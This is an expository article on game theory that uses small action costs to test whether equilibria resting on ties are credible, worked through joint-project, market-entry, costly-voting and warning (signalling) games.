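# Small action costs and weak dominance: testing which equilibria of a game are credible

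## Weak dominance, ties and credible equilibria

Game theory studies situations in which one person's best choice depends on what others choose. Its standard prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only her own. Many games have more than one Nash equilibrium, and game theorists find some of them hard to believe, often because of a tie. A tie occurs when two actions give a player the same payoff against the others' choices. If an equilibrium depends on her picking one of them, she has no reason, based on her payoffs, to pick it over the other.

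A small action cost can be used to test a doubtful equilibrium. The analyst subtracts a tiny amount from a player's payoff whenever she takes a given action, then solves the game again to see whether the equilibrium survives. The cost may eliminate the equilibrium or strengthen it. The test is one of many rules, called refinements, that discard some equilibria as unreasonable. Many refinements grew out of a concern about whether threats are credible.

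### Strategies, payoffs and best responses

A payoff is a number that measures how much a player likes an outcome; when outcomes are uncertain, she compares expected payoffs. A strategy is a complete plan, with an action for every point at which the player might have to move. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, points out that the plan has to cover even points that its own earlier actions rule out. This matters because a threat is a plan for a situation that may never come up, and we can't judge the threat without knowing the plan. In a game where all players move once, simultaneously, a strategy is just an action.

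A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff she can get against given strategies of the others. There may be several, so Osborne (2005), in *Strategic and extensive games*, defines a player's best response function as one that returns a set of actions. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. It must be at least as good as any alternative but need not be better, so an equilibrium strategy can tie with another strategy.

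In a joint-project game, two players choose at the same time between Join and Skip. If both join, the project succeeds and each gets 1. Otherwise each gets 0, including a player who joined alone.

| | Other player joins | Other player skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Join** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Skip** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

(Join, Join) is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switched to Skip would drop from 1 to 0. (Skip, Skip) is also an equilibrium. One person cannot complete the project, so a player who switched to Join would still get 0 and gain nothing. There are no other equilibria. If one player joins and the other skips, the one who skips could gain 1 by joining. There are no mixed equilibria either, because if one player joins with any positive probability, the other strictly prefers Join.

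### Strict and weak dominance

A strategy is weakly dominated if some other strategy is never worse and is better against at least one choice of the opponents. A strategy that is not weakly dominated is admissible. Join and Skip both give a payoff of 0 if the partner skips, but if the partner joins, Join gives 1 and Skip gives 0. Join therefore weakly dominates Skip. In (Skip, Skip), both players use inadmissible strategies, even though each is playing a best response to the other.

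Strict dominance is a stronger relation, in which one strategy is worse than another whatever the opponents do. In Osborne's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a suspect who informs on her partner gets 3 instead of 2 if the partner stays quiet, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner informs too, so staying quiet is strictly dominated. No Nash equilibrium can contain a strictly dominated strategy, because the player would always gain by switching to the strategy that dominates it. A weakly dominated strategy can be part of an equilibrium, but only if it ties with the strategy that dominates it against the opponents' equilibrium choices.

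Dominance can be hard to spot because the better strategy may be a random mixture of actions. In an example from Osborne, one action yields 2 or 1, depending on the opponent's move, and two others yield 3 or 0 and 0 or 5. Neither alternative beats the first action against both moves, but playing the 3-or-0 action three quarters of the time and the 0-or-5 action one quarter of the time does, with expected payoffs of 2.25 and 1.25.

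*Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) defines a strict equilibrium as one in which each player's strategy is the only best response to the others', so any player who changed strategy alone would lose. (Join, Join) is strict, but (Skip, Skip) is not. A strict equilibrium never contains a weakly dominated strategy, since the dominating strategy would do at least as well against the others' strategies and the best response would no longer be unique. An equilibrium with no weakly dominated strategies need not be strict, as a game with an order of moves will show.

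### Empty threats and the entry game

An entrant decides whether to stay Out of a market or go In. If the entrant stays Out, it gets 0 and the incumbent firm gets 2. If it goes In, the incumbent either Fights, say with a price war, or Accommodates. The entrant gets −1 if the incumbent Fights and 1 if it Accommodates. The incumbent gets 1 in both cases.

| | Incumbent plans Fight | Incumbent plans Accommodate |
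|---|---|---|
| **Entrant chooses Out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Entrant chooses In** | −1, 1 | 1, 1 |

(The entrant's payoff comes first.)

This is Osborne's variant of a standard example, with 1 subtracted from each of the entrant's payoffs, which doesn't affect anyone's choices. In the standard version the incumbent gets 0 from fighting, so a price war hurts it. That version has two Nash equilibria in which no player randomises. In one, the entrant goes In and the incumbent accommodates. In the other, the incumbent plans to fight, and the entrant, expecting this, stays Out. The second is an equilibrium because, when the entrant stays Out, the incumbent gets 2 whatever it planned to do.

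Reinhard Selten, a German economist, objected to equilibria of this kind in a 1965 paper on competition among a few firms. Van Damme explains that the incumbent cannot bind itself in advance, so if the entrant plays In, the incumbent will choose a payoff of 1 over 0. The entrant can foresee this, so it should not expect a price war, which would require a rational firm to act against its own interest.

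Selten's remedy was subgame perfection. A subgame is the part of a game that remains after some sequence of moves, provided the next player knows exactly which moves have been made. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In the standard entry game, the subgame after In contains only the incumbent's choice, and Fight is not optimal there, so (Out, Fight) is not subgame perfect. The only subgame perfect equilibrium is (In, Accommodate). In short games, backward induction gives the same answer by solving the last move first and working back to the start.

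In his Nobel lecture, *Multistage Game Models and Delay Supergames*, Selten (1994) called subgame perfection the simplest refinement of ordinary equilibrium. He had already found it insufficient in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), because it did not remove every difficulty with parts of the game that play never reaches. In that paper he renamed the old concept "subgame perfect" and kept the word "perfect" for a stricter one, based on the idea that players occasionally make mistakes.

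If the incumbent's payoff from fighting is raised back to 1, Fight and Accommodate give it the same payoff after In, so both (Out, Fight) and (In, Accommodate) are subgame perfect. Osborne notes that backward induction breaks down here because the entrant cannot use it to predict what the incumbent will do. If the incumbent fights with probability p, the entrant's expected payoff from In is 1 − 2p, so the entrant goes In when p is below one half and stays Out when it is above. Every value of p is optimal for the incumbent, so there are infinitely many equilibria.

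Selten's argument therefore does not apply to this version of the game. The threat to fight is no longer irrational, since the incumbent loses nothing by carrying it out. Weak dominance does not rule out the threat either, because the incumbent's two strategies give the same payoff against both Out and In, so neither dominates the other. Every strategy in the game is admissible, and no equilibrium is strict.

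If the incumbent could commit to fighting, which the game as it stands does not allow, staying Out would be the sensible reply. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, recommends adding that ability to the game as an earlier move, "commit to fight", rather than accepting equilibria that fail subgame perfection. The same advice applies to ties. Someone who finds (Out, Fight) plausible because firms care about their reputations has in mind a game with different payoffs, and should write that game down.

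### Beliefs on and off the path

Subgame perfection depends on players seeing what has happened. An information set is a group of decision points that a player cannot tell apart when she has to move. A subgame must contain all of an information set or none of it, so in a game with hidden information the only subgame may be the whole game. In that case, subgame perfection adds nothing to Nash equilibrium.

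Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, shows this with another entry game. The entrant is Strong or Weak with equal probability, and only the entrant knows which. After entry, the incumbent gets 50 from colluding with either type, 0 from fighting a Strong entrant and 1 from fighting a Weak one. Fighting is much worse than colluding in both cases, but an equilibrium in which the threat of fighting keeps the entrant out is still subgame perfect, because the incumbent does not know which type it faces and so no subgame begins at its move.

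Perfect Bayesian equilibrium, or PBE, closes this gap by making beliefs part of the equilibrium. At every information set the player holds a belief, which assigns a probability to each point in the game where she might be. Her strategy from there on must be best given that belief and the others' strategies. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, determines the belief at every information set that equilibrium play reaches with positive probability. At the other information sets, the rule cannot be applied because it would require dividing by zero. Beliefs there are called off-path beliefs, and the basic definition of PBE does not restrict them. Osborne calls this version "weak sequential equilibrium"; some authors reserve the name PBE for a definition with further conditions.

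In Rasmusen's example, PBE rules out the incumbent's threat to fight, since no belief about the entrant's type makes fighting worth more than 1. He then raises the payoff from fighting a Weak entrant to 60. If the entrant is equally likely to be Weak or Strong, fighting is worth 30 on average and the incumbent colludes. But suppose the incumbent would believe that an unexpected entrant is Strong with probability only 0.1. Fighting is then worth 54, which is more than colluding, so the threat is credible and both types stay out. This too is a PBE. The incumbent's belief contradicts nothing, because entry never happens, but Rasmusen objects that nothing justifies it either, since there is no reason why weak entrants should enter by mistake nine times as often as strong ones. Any belief that puts the chance of a Strong entrant below one sixth would support the same equilibrium.

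PBE does not rule out (Skip, Skip) either, and the equilibrium does not depend on odd beliefs. The joint-project game can be written as a sequence in which player 1 moves first and player 2 moves without seeing player 1's choice. Player 2 then has one information set, containing the point after Join and the point after Skip. Play is certain to reach it, so Bayes' rule applies, and if player 1's strategy is Skip, player 2 must believe with certainty that player 1 skipped. Given that belief, Join and Skip both give player 2 a payoff of 0, so Skip is a best response. By the same reasoning, Skip is a best response for player 1. If either player joined unexpectedly, nobody would have a later move in which to react, so there are no off-path beliefs to question. Van Damme states the general result that every Nash equilibrium of a simultaneous-move game is a sequential equilibrium, a concept stricter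 than PBE.

In the entry game the incumbent sees the entrant's move, so each information set contains a single decision node and beliefs are trivial. Both (Out, Fight) and (In, Accommodate) are therefore also perfect Bayesian equilibria.

### How to find the ties

The standard concepts do not rule out these equilibria, so we have to look for ties directly. For a given equilibrium, we check each information set, including those that play does not reach. At each one, we hold fixed the other players' strategies and the player's belief about where she is, and compute the expected payoff of each available action, assuming she follows her own plan afterwards. If more than one action gives the highest payoff, we record a tie.

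It matters that actions are compared at the information set and not only at the start of the game. In the standard entry game, Fight and Accommodate both bring the incumbent 2 if the entrant stays Out, so the two plans tie, but only because the incumbent never has to act. At the incumbent's decision point, Fight brings 0 and Accommodate brings 1. In the version with equal payoffs, the tie remains after the entrant enters.

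A marked tie is not a problem by itself. The next step is to switch the player to the other action on her list and check whether the remaining players would still want to play their equilibrium actions. If they would not, the equilibrium depends on how she breaks the tie.

| Equilibrium | Where the tie is | If the player switches |
|---|---|---|
| (Join, Join) | None: 1 against 0 | – |
| (Skip, Skip) | Each player, 0 against 0 | The other player now prefers Join |
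| (Out, Fight) | Incumbent after In, 1 against 1 | The entrant now prefers In |
| (In, Accommodate) | Incumbent after In, 1 against 1 | The entrant now prefers Out |

The last row shows that (In, Accommodate), the equilibrium most people would call reasonable, depends on the incumbent's indifference as much as the threat does.

### Is an equilibrium that needs a tie worth believing?

Rasmusen rejects such equilibria because they are not robust to small changes in the game. A slight chance that the other player will do something unexpected can make one of the tied actions strictly worse, and such chances are common in real situations. (Skip, Skip) is an extreme case, since any probability that the partner joins, however small, is a reason to join.

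But a blanket rule against ties would exclude too many equilibria, including the only one in Matching Pennies. In this game, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, and each is indifferent between the two. Osborne grants that a player in such an equilibrium has no positive reason to stick to it, but he also cites a 1973 result by John Harsanyi that partly justifies it. If small random shocks disturb everyone's payoffs and each player sees only her own shock, then players typically have a single best action, and as the shocks shrink, the overall pattern of play approaches the original random one.

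Experience can also support a tied choice. Osborne imagines an entrant who has played the entry game hundreds of times against different incumbents, all of whom accommodated. Such an entrant can reasonably expect accommodation again, so going In is the right choice, even though a newcomer would think it risky. Experience gives less support to (Out, Fight), because an entrant that always stays Out never sees how an incumbent responds to entry, and its fear of a price war could persist untested. Players stuck at (Skip, Skip) see each other skip every time, so their beliefs are accurate but still give them no reason to prefer Skip.

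Van Damme has an example in which relying on a tie seems harmless. Player 1 picks a number x between 0 and 1, and player 2 sees it and picks a number y between 0 and 1. Player 1 gets xy and player 2 gets (1 − x)y. For any x below 1, player 2 does best with y = 1. At x = 1 she gets nothing whatever she picks, but in the only subgame perfect equilibrium player 1 chooses 1 and player 2 answers with 1. The tie matters little here because nearby outcomes don't need one. At x = 0.99, for example, player 2 strictly prefers y = 1 and player 1 gets 0.99. (Skip, Skip) has no such outcomes near it, because a player who is indifferent when the partner is certain to skip strictly prefers Join once the partner is even slightly likely to join.

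## Putting a small cost on one action

(Skip, Skip) and both equilibria of the entry game depend on a tie. Adding a cost c > 0, however small, to one of the tied actions breaks the tie, so we add one and solve the game again. The result depends on which action has the cost and when the player incurs it.

### What a cost does to dominance

Suppose strategy S weakly dominates strategy D. If using D also lowers the player's payoff by some c > 0, then D is worse than S by at least c whatever the opponents do. D is now strictly dominated, so the player never uses it in a Nash equilibrium, however small c is.

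If the cost falls on S instead, D becomes better by c wherever the two strategies used to tie, and S is still better wherever its advantage was larger than c. If c is smaller than S's largest advantage, neither strategy dominates the other any more. If c is larger, the cost also makes D better everywhere S used to be better, so D strictly dominates S.

Two strategies can also be equivalent, meaning that they give equal payoffs against every strategy of the opponent. The incumbent's Fight and Accommodate are equivalent in the version of the entry game where both give it a payoff of 1. Adding a cost to either one makes it dominated by the other, and the dominance is strict if the player incurs the cost whatever the opponent does.

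The condition "always pays" matters because D and S may tie against some choice of the opponents. If the player doesn't incur the cost in that case, they still tie, so D is only weakly dominated and can still be part of a Nash equilibrium.

### The joint-project game with a cost

Suppose skipping costs c, perhaps because colleagues reproach anyone who stays away. Skip now gives −c whatever the partner does, while Join still gives 1 if the partner joins and 0 otherwise. Join is therefore strictly better, and (Join, Join) is the only equilibrium. This holds even if only player 1 has the cost, because player 1 still joins, and player 2 then gets 1 from joining and 0 from skipping.

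If joining costs c instead, the payoffs are:

| | Other player joins | Other player skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Join** | 1 − c, 1 − c | −c, 0 |
| **Skip** | 0, −c | 0, 0 |

(Skip, Skip) is now strict, because a player who joined alone would get −c instead of 0. (Join, Join) is also strict if c is below 1. In a third equilibrium, both players randomise. If the partner joins with probability q, joining has an expected payoff of q − c and skipping gives 0, so a player is indifferent only when q = c. Each player therefore joins with probability c. The project succeeds with probability c², and each player's expected payoff is 0, the same as if both had skipped.

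Here it does matter that both players pay for joining. If only player 1 pays, player 2 is still indifferent when player 1 skips, so (Skip, Skip) is not strict. Player 2 could join with any probability up to c and skipping would still be optimal for player 1, so the game has infinitely many equilibria in which player 1 skips.

A common error is to test a cost on only one of the two actions. Testing only a cost on Skip leads people to reject (Skip, Skip), while testing only a cost on Join leads them to accept it. In practice the cost more often falls on the active choice, since joining a project takes time and effort and staying at home usually takes none. The more realistic cost therefore supports (Skip, Skip), the equilibrium that looked less credible.

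### The belief threshold

A small cost can make an equilibrium strict without making it safe. With c = 0.01, Skip is the best choice only if the player thinks the probability that her partner will join is below 1%. At 2%, joining gives her 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01 on average, so she should join.

This 1% is the belief threshold of (Skip, Skip). An equilibrium's belief threshold is the highest probability a player can assign to the opponent making the other move and still have no reason to switch herself. We can calculate it for any strict equilibrium of a game with two players and two actions each. Let L be what the player loses by switching if the opponent sticks to the equilibrium, and G what she gains by switching if the opponent makes the other move. If she thinks the other move has probability r, she does better by switching when rG > (1 − r)L, or r > L/(L + G). For Skip, L is c and G is 1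 − c, so the threshold is c. For Join, L is 1 − c and G is c, so the threshold is 1 − c, or 99% in the example. Before we added the cost, the threshold of (Skip, Skip) was zero.

*p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) generalizes this idea to p-dominance. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's action is a best response whenever that player believes, with probability at least p, that the others will play their equilibrium actions. With c = 0.01, (Join, Join) is p-dominant for p as low as 0.01, and (Skip, Skip) only for p of 0.99 or more.

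Kajii and Morris (1995), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, used this measure to ask which equilibria survive when players are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs. They showed that an equilibrium survives if the players' values of p add up to less than one. In the joint-project game the sum for (Join, Join) is 2c, so (Join, Join) survives for any cost below one half. They also showed that exactly one equilibrium survives in almost all two-player, two-action games. (Skip, Skip) therefore does not survive, even though the cost has made it strict.

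### The entry game: paying when the fight happens

In the entry game, the incumbent gets 1 after entry whether it fights or accommodates. Suppose a price war costs it an extra c > 0. After In, Fight now gives the incumbent 1 − c and Accommodate gives it 1, so it accommodates. The entrant then has no reason to stay Out, because it gets 1 from In and 0 from Out. (In, Accommodate) is therefore the only subgame perfect equilibrium, and it is strict.

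If the cost falls on Accommodate, perhaps because the incumbent's managers dislike sharing a market, the incumbent fights after entry. The entrant would get −1 from In, so it chooses Out, and (Out, Fight) is the only subgame perfect equilibrium. A cost of a millionth is enough to determine whether the market has one firm or two. This assumes that the entrant knows which action has the cost; if only the incumbent knew, the entrant would have to guess.

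In the first case, (Out, Fight) is still a Nash equilibrium, but subgame perfection rules it out. The entrant stays out, so the incumbent never fights, never incurs c, and gets 2 whichever plan it has. In the second case, the incumbent does accommodate in (In, Accommodate), so it incurs c. It would gain c by switching to Fight, so this is no longer even a Nash equilibrium.

### The entry game: paying to be ready

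Suppose the incumbent can fight only if it keeps spare capacity, which costs c whether or not anyone enters. If the entrant stays Out, the plan to fight gives the incumbent 2 − c and the plan to accommodate gives 2. If the entrant goes In, the payoffs are 1 − c and 1. Fight is now strictly dominated, so (Out, Fight) is no longer a Nash equilibrium and only (In, Accommodate) is left.

| Action with the cost | When the incumbent pays | Nash equilibria without randomising | Subgame perfect |
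|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | Only if it fights | (In, Accommodate), (Out, Fight) | (In, Accommodate) |
| Fight | Whenever it is ready to fight | (In, Accommodate) | (In, Accommodate) |
| Accommodate | Only if it accommodates | (Out, Fight) | (Out, Fight) |

Putting the cost at the wrong moment is therefore another common error. *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine, 1987) gives the general reason. It examines which equilibria become strict after some arbitrarily small change in payoffs. If the change can depend on the players' whole strategies, every Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises can be made strict, because we can add a small bonus for each player at exactly that combination of strategies. Many of these equilibria cannot be made strict if the change can depend only on how the game ends. When the entrant stays Out, the game ends at the same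 point whatever the incumbent had planned, so no change in the payoffs at that point can make one of the incumbent's two plans better than the other.

A standing cost is a change of the more permissive kind. We could equally well assume a standing cost of being ready to accommodate, which would make (Out, Fight) a strict equilibrium. Some change of this kind supports any equilibrium in which no player randomises, so its existence is no evidence for the equilibrium. We need an independent reason to think that the player really bears the cost.

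The calculation above assumes that the entrant cannot see whether the incumbent has paid for spare capacity. If it can, the payment is an earlier move in the game, and its cost is sunk by the time the entrant decides. Once the incumbent has paid, Fight and Accommodate both give it 1 − c after entry, so the tie returns. In one subgame perfect equilibrium, the incumbent pays, plans to fight, and keeps the entrant out, which leaves it with 2 − c instead of 1. In another, the incumbent would accommodate even with the spare capacity, so it does not pay and the entrant comes in.

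In Rasmusen's lawsuit example, an early payment makes a threat to go to trial credible. A plaintiff with a weak case sues in the hope of a settlement. Suppose that filing costs the plaintiff 5, a trial costs the plaintiff 30 and the defendant 40, and the expected award is 10. If the plaintiff pays for the trial only when it takes place, giving up is better than spending 30 to win 10. The defendant foresees this and refuses to settle, so the plaintiff never sues. But if the plaintiff pays the lawyer the same 30 in advance, with no refund, going to trial is worth 10 more than giving up. The defendant now expects to lose 50 at trial and will settle for 50, which leaves the plaintiff a profit of 15.

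Standing costs also matter in repeated games, where players use threats of later punishment to support cooperation. Abreu and Rubinstein (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studied two players who care about both their payoffs and the complexity of their strategies. The model represents each strategy as a simple machine and measures its complexity by the number of internal states. If a state exists only to punish a move that never happens, a player can delete it without losing anything, just as the incumbent can sell capacity it never uses. Abreu and Rubinstein found that introducing these costs changes the set of equilibria abruptly. But Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, showed that the full range of equilibrium payoffs returns if memory is costly and players can randomise over machines.

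### Three voters who agree

In an election, a voter's actions often give the same payoff, because one vote rarely changes the result. Suppose three voters all prefer candidate A to candidate B. Each gets 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. A coin toss settles a tied vote, including when nobody votes.

If voting is free, it is an equilibrium for all three to vote for B. A voter who switched to A would change the count from 3–0 to 2–1, and B would still win. Elkind, Markakis and colleagues (2014) point out in *Equilibria of Plurality Voting* that in any election with at least three voters where the candidate with the most votes wins, it is an equilibrium for everyone to vote for the same candidate, whatever the voters prefer. In the three-voter game, voting for A weakly dominates both voting for B and abstaining, so every voter in this equilibrium plays a weakly dominated strategy.

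Now suppose that casting a vote costs c, with c below one half. We can find all the equilibria without randomisation in a few steps:

- Nobody votes for B. Abstaining saves c and never lowers A's chance of winning, so it strictly dominates voting for B.
- It is not an equilibrium for everyone to abstain. The coin gives each voter 1/2 on average, and a voter who went to the polls alone would get 1 − c, which is more.
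- It is not an equilibrium for two or three people to vote for A. Any of them could stay at home, A would still win, and she would save c.
- It is an equilibrium for exactly one person to vote for A. If she stayed at home she would get 1/2 instead of 1 − c. The other two already get 1 and would only lose c by voting.

So there are three such equilibria, one for each possible voter. All three are strict, and A wins each by a single vote. If c is above one half, even a decisive vote isn't worth casting, so nobody votes.

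All three voting for A was an equilibrium when voting was free, but it isn't one now. The cost applies to voting for A as well as to voting for B, so voting for A no longer dominates abstaining. Anyone who stops after the first step, which removes the bad equilibrium, and concludes that all three will vote for A has removed an action without recomputing how the other players respond.

Elkind and colleagues prove a more general version for "lazy" voters, who get a tiny benefit from abstaining when their vote would not affect the result. If one candidate has more votes than any other in equilibrium, then exactly one person has voted. They compare these voters with "truth-biased" ones, who never abstain and get a tiny benefit from voting for their real favourite. Truth-biased voters would also abandon the equilibrium in which all three vote for B, since each could switch to A without affecting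 the result and get the benefit. All three would then vote for A, so both small changes remove the bad equilibrium but predict very different turnout.

Truth bias and laziness can even lead to different winners. Elkind and colleagues' example has four voters and three candidates, X, Y and Z, with ties broken alphabetically. One voter likes Y best, three like Z best, and all four like X least. If the voters are truth-biased, everyone votes for her favourite and Z wins 3–1. If they are lazy, the only equilibrium is for Y's supporter to vote alone, and Y wins. If one of Z's supporters also voted, she would only create a 1–1 tie, which Y would win alphabetically, so she abstains. Y's supporter votes because otherwise all three candidates would tie at zero and X would win.

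### What is known about costly voting

De Sinopoli and Iannantuoni (2005) proved the main general theorem in *On the generic strategic stability of Nash equilibria if voting is costly*. It covers elections in which the candidate with the most votes wins and voting has a positive cost for every voter. For almost all combinations of payoffs and costs, such an election has finitely many Nash equilibria, all of them regular. In a regular equilibrium, a player who does not randomise strictly prefers her choice, and the equations that make the other players indifferent determine their probabilities locally. A small change in payoffs therefore moves a regular equilibrium only slightly. So each equilibrium is also stable by itself, which means roughly that any slightly disturbed version of the game has an equilibrium close to it.

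In the three-voter game, there are infinitely many equilibria if voting is free. For example, if two people vote for A, the third can do anything, including randomise in any proportion. With a cost below one half, there are exactly seven equilibria. In three of them, one person votes and the others abstain. In another three, two people randomise and the third abstains, and in the last, all three randomise. One half is one of the exceptional costs that the theorem allows for. At that cost, if two people abstain, the third is indifferent between voting and abstaining, so there are again infinitely many equilibria.

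This does not follow from Harsanyi's older theorem that almost all games have only regular equilibria, as Kalandrakis (2005) explains in *On Participation Games with Complete Information*. Harsanyi's argument varies the payoff of every outcome separately. In an election, a voter gets the same payoff from every count that elects the same candidate at the same cost to her, so there are far fewer numbers to vary. Kalandrakis instead proved the result for two candidates by varying only the voting costs.

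The theorem makes plain Nash equilibrium a much better tool for these games. In *On Asymmetric Behaviors if Voting Is Costly* (2005), De Sinopoli and Iannantuoni say that Nash equilibrium seems adequate when voting is costly, whereas even quite strong refinements are not restrictive enough when it is free. They also show that in any equilibrium without randomisation, people who vote and rank the candidates in the same order must vote for the same one. If two of them voted for different candidates, both candidates would have to be tied for the win, since otherwise one of the votes would be wasted. At least one of the two people would then not be voting for their shared favourite among the tied candidates, and could make that candidate win outright by switching.

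But a cost doesn't remove every odd-looking vote. De Sinopoli and Iannantuoni construct an election with nine voters and three candidates in which some voters randomise. Two voters have identical payoffs of 13 if A wins, 10 if B wins and 0 if C wins, and each has a voting cost of only 0.01. In equilibrium one votes for A and the other for B. The second voter strictly prefers voting for B, because B would often tie with C without her vote, and she is willing to give up her favourite to keep C out. The equilibrium is regular, so small changes in the payoffs won't remove it.

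In other models of costly voting, people who vote always choose their favourite. Arzumanyan and Polborn (2017) found this in every equilibrium of their model with several candidates, unlike earlier work with a fixed set of voters. The nine-voter election shows that their result does not extend to all elections with costly voting.

### The turnout problem

The cost gets rid of the equilibrium in which everyone votes for B, but in a large electorate it also leaves almost nobody voting. With a million voters who all prefer A, exactly one person votes in any equilibrium without randomisation. Suppose instead that each of n voters votes for A with probability q. A vote matters only if everyone else stays at home, in which case it raises the chance of an A victory from 1/2 to 1. Voters are therefore indifferent between voting and staying at home when half the probability that everyone else abstains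 equals the cost c, or (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ = 2c. With c = 0.01 and three voters, q is about 0.86. With a million voters, the expected number of votes is only about 3.9.

Political scientists call this the paradox of voting. According to *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025), Anthony Downs noted in 1957 that a rational voter weighs the cost of voting against a benefit she gets only if her vote is decisive. A vote is almost never decisive in a large electorate, so only people with zero or tiny costs should turn out. Morris Fiorina saw turnout as a serious problem for rational choice theory.

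Predicted turnout can be higher if voters disagree. Suppose a million people prefer A and a million prefer B, and voting costs each of them less than one half. Then everyone voting is an equilibrium, because anyone who stayed home would turn a tie into a defeat. In 1983 Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal showed that large electorates can have equilibria with high turnout. Many researchers suspected that these equilibria were fragile, partly because Palfrey and Rosenthal found in 1985 that the turnout rate falls to zero as the electorate grows if each voter's cost is private information drawn from a fixed distribution.

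*Robust Rational Turnout* (Kalandrakis, 2006) showed that the high-turnout equilibria are more robust than this suggests. When all voters have the same cost, every equilibrium is regular except at a finite number of cost levels. The high-turnout equilibria therefore survive when voters are slightly uncertain about each other's costs, if the size of the electorate is fixed. This is consistent with the 1985 result, in which the uncertainty stays fixed and the electorate grows.

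Another way to get realistic turnout is to assume that some people always vote, for example out of duty. *No Midcost Democracy* (Gersbach, Schichl and Tejada, 2025) makes this assumption for a choice between two options, one of which has majority support. The remaining citizens vote only if the chance of affecting the result justifies the cost. The majority's option wins in every equilibrium if the cost is negligible or high. At intermediate costs there are additional equilibria in which the expected number of votes is the same for both options, so the majority wins only half the time. Gersbach and colleagues note that the cost of voting can never be zero, because people need time to inform themselves and fill in a ballot. But their result means that we can't infer the effect of a moderate cost from the effect of a tiny one.

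## How a small cost changes beliefs when information is hidden

If one player knows something that another doesn't, a small cost can also change what the uninformed player infers from the informed player's move. The following warning game shows how.

A place is dangerous with probability 0.1 and safe otherwise, and only the sender knows which. She either warns the receiver or says nothing. The receiver sees whether she warned him and then stays or leaves. Both get 1 if he leaves a dangerous place or stays in a safe one, and 0 otherwise, minus a cost c for the sender if she warned him.

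This is a signalling game, in which an informed player moves first and an uninformed player responds to what he sees. If c = 0 it is also a game of cheap talk, because the messages themselves don't affect anyone's payoff.

### When warnings are free

Let x be the probability that the receiver leaves after a warning, and y the probability that he leaves after silence. If the place is dangerous, the sender gets x from warning and y from silence. If it is safe, she gets 1 − x from warning and 1 − y from silence. There are three kinds of perfect Bayesian equilibrium:

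- **Informative (x > y).** The sender warns only if there is danger, so the receiver leaves after a warning and stays after silence. Both players get 1.
- **Reversed (x < y).** The sender warns only if the place is safe, so the receiver leaves after silence and stays after a warning. Both players again get 1.
- **Uninformative (x = y).** The receiver's beliefs after the two messages must average out to 0.1, so after at least one of them he thinks danger is unlikely and stays. Since x = y, he then stays after both. Each player gets 0.9 on average.

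The sender can produce the uninformative outcome in many ways. She can stay silent in both states, which makes a warning an off-path move. The receiver must then believe that the probability of danger after a surprise warning would be at most one half. She can also toss a coin to decide whether to warn. The receiver then learns nothing from either message, and there are no off-path beliefs to question because both messages are sent. Her messages can even carry some information. If she warns half the time in danger and a tenth of the time in safety, a warning raises the probability of danger from 0.1 to about 0.36, and the receiver still stays.

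### When warnings cost something

Now let c be between 0 and 1. The sender gains from warning in danger if x − y > c, and in safety if y − x > c. She cannot be indifferent in both states, because x − y and y − x cannot both equal c. The coin-toss equilibrium therefore disappears, since she won't send a costly message that makes no difference.

| Equilibrium | Sender in danger | Sender in safety | Receiver | Sender's average payoff |
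|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | Warns | Silent | Leaves only after a warning | 1 − 0.1c |
| Reversed | Silent | Warns | Leaves only after silence | 1 − 0.9c |
| Silent | Silent | Silent | Stays | 0.9 |
| Partly reversed | Silent | Warns with probability 8/9 | Stays after a warning, leaves after silence with probability c | 0.9 − 0.8c |

The partly reversed equilibrium is easy to miss because both players randomise. A safe sender stays silent one time in nine, so silence is equally likely to come from a safe place (0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1) and a dangerous one (0.1). The receiver is then indifferent between staying and leaving. If he leaves with probability c, a safe sender's expected loss from silence equals the cost of a warning.

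The silent equilibrium survives because the cost doesn't restrict the off-path belief. After an unexpected warning, the receiver can keep his original estimate of 0.1, which Rasmusen calls a passive conjecture, and ignore the warning. Sequential equilibrium, the stricter form of PBE, doesn't rule this out, because every PBE of a signalling game like this one is also sequential, as Zeng (2025) points out in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*. But the silent equilibrium is as fragile as (Skip, Skip) with a cost of joining, because a sender in danger has a belief threshold of only c.

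### The intuitive criterion

In 1987 In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed a restriction on off-path beliefs called the intuitive criterion. It asks who could possibly want to send a message that the equilibrium leaves unused. Game theorists call each thing the sender might know a "type" of sender, so the warning game has a danger type and a safe type. The test has two steps:

1. For each type, find the highest payoff she could get from the unused message, assuming only that the receiver responds optimally to some belief. If this is less than her equilibrium payoff, the receiver must give that type probability zero.
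2. For each type that is left, find the lowest payoff she could get from the message if the receiver responds optimally to some belief about the remaining types. If this is more than her equilibrium payoff for any of them, the equilibrium fails.

In the silent equilibrium, the safe type gets 1 and the danger type gets 0. If c is above 0, the safe type can get at most 1 − c by warning, which is less than 1, so the receiver must conclude that a warning comes from the danger type. He would then leave, which gives the danger type 1 − c instead of 0. The silent equilibrium therefore fails the test for any cost between 0 and 1.

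If c = 0, a safe type still gets 1 when she warns and the receiver ignores her, so the first step doesn't exclude her. The receiver can still believe that a warning means danger with probability 0.1, and the equilibrium passes the test.

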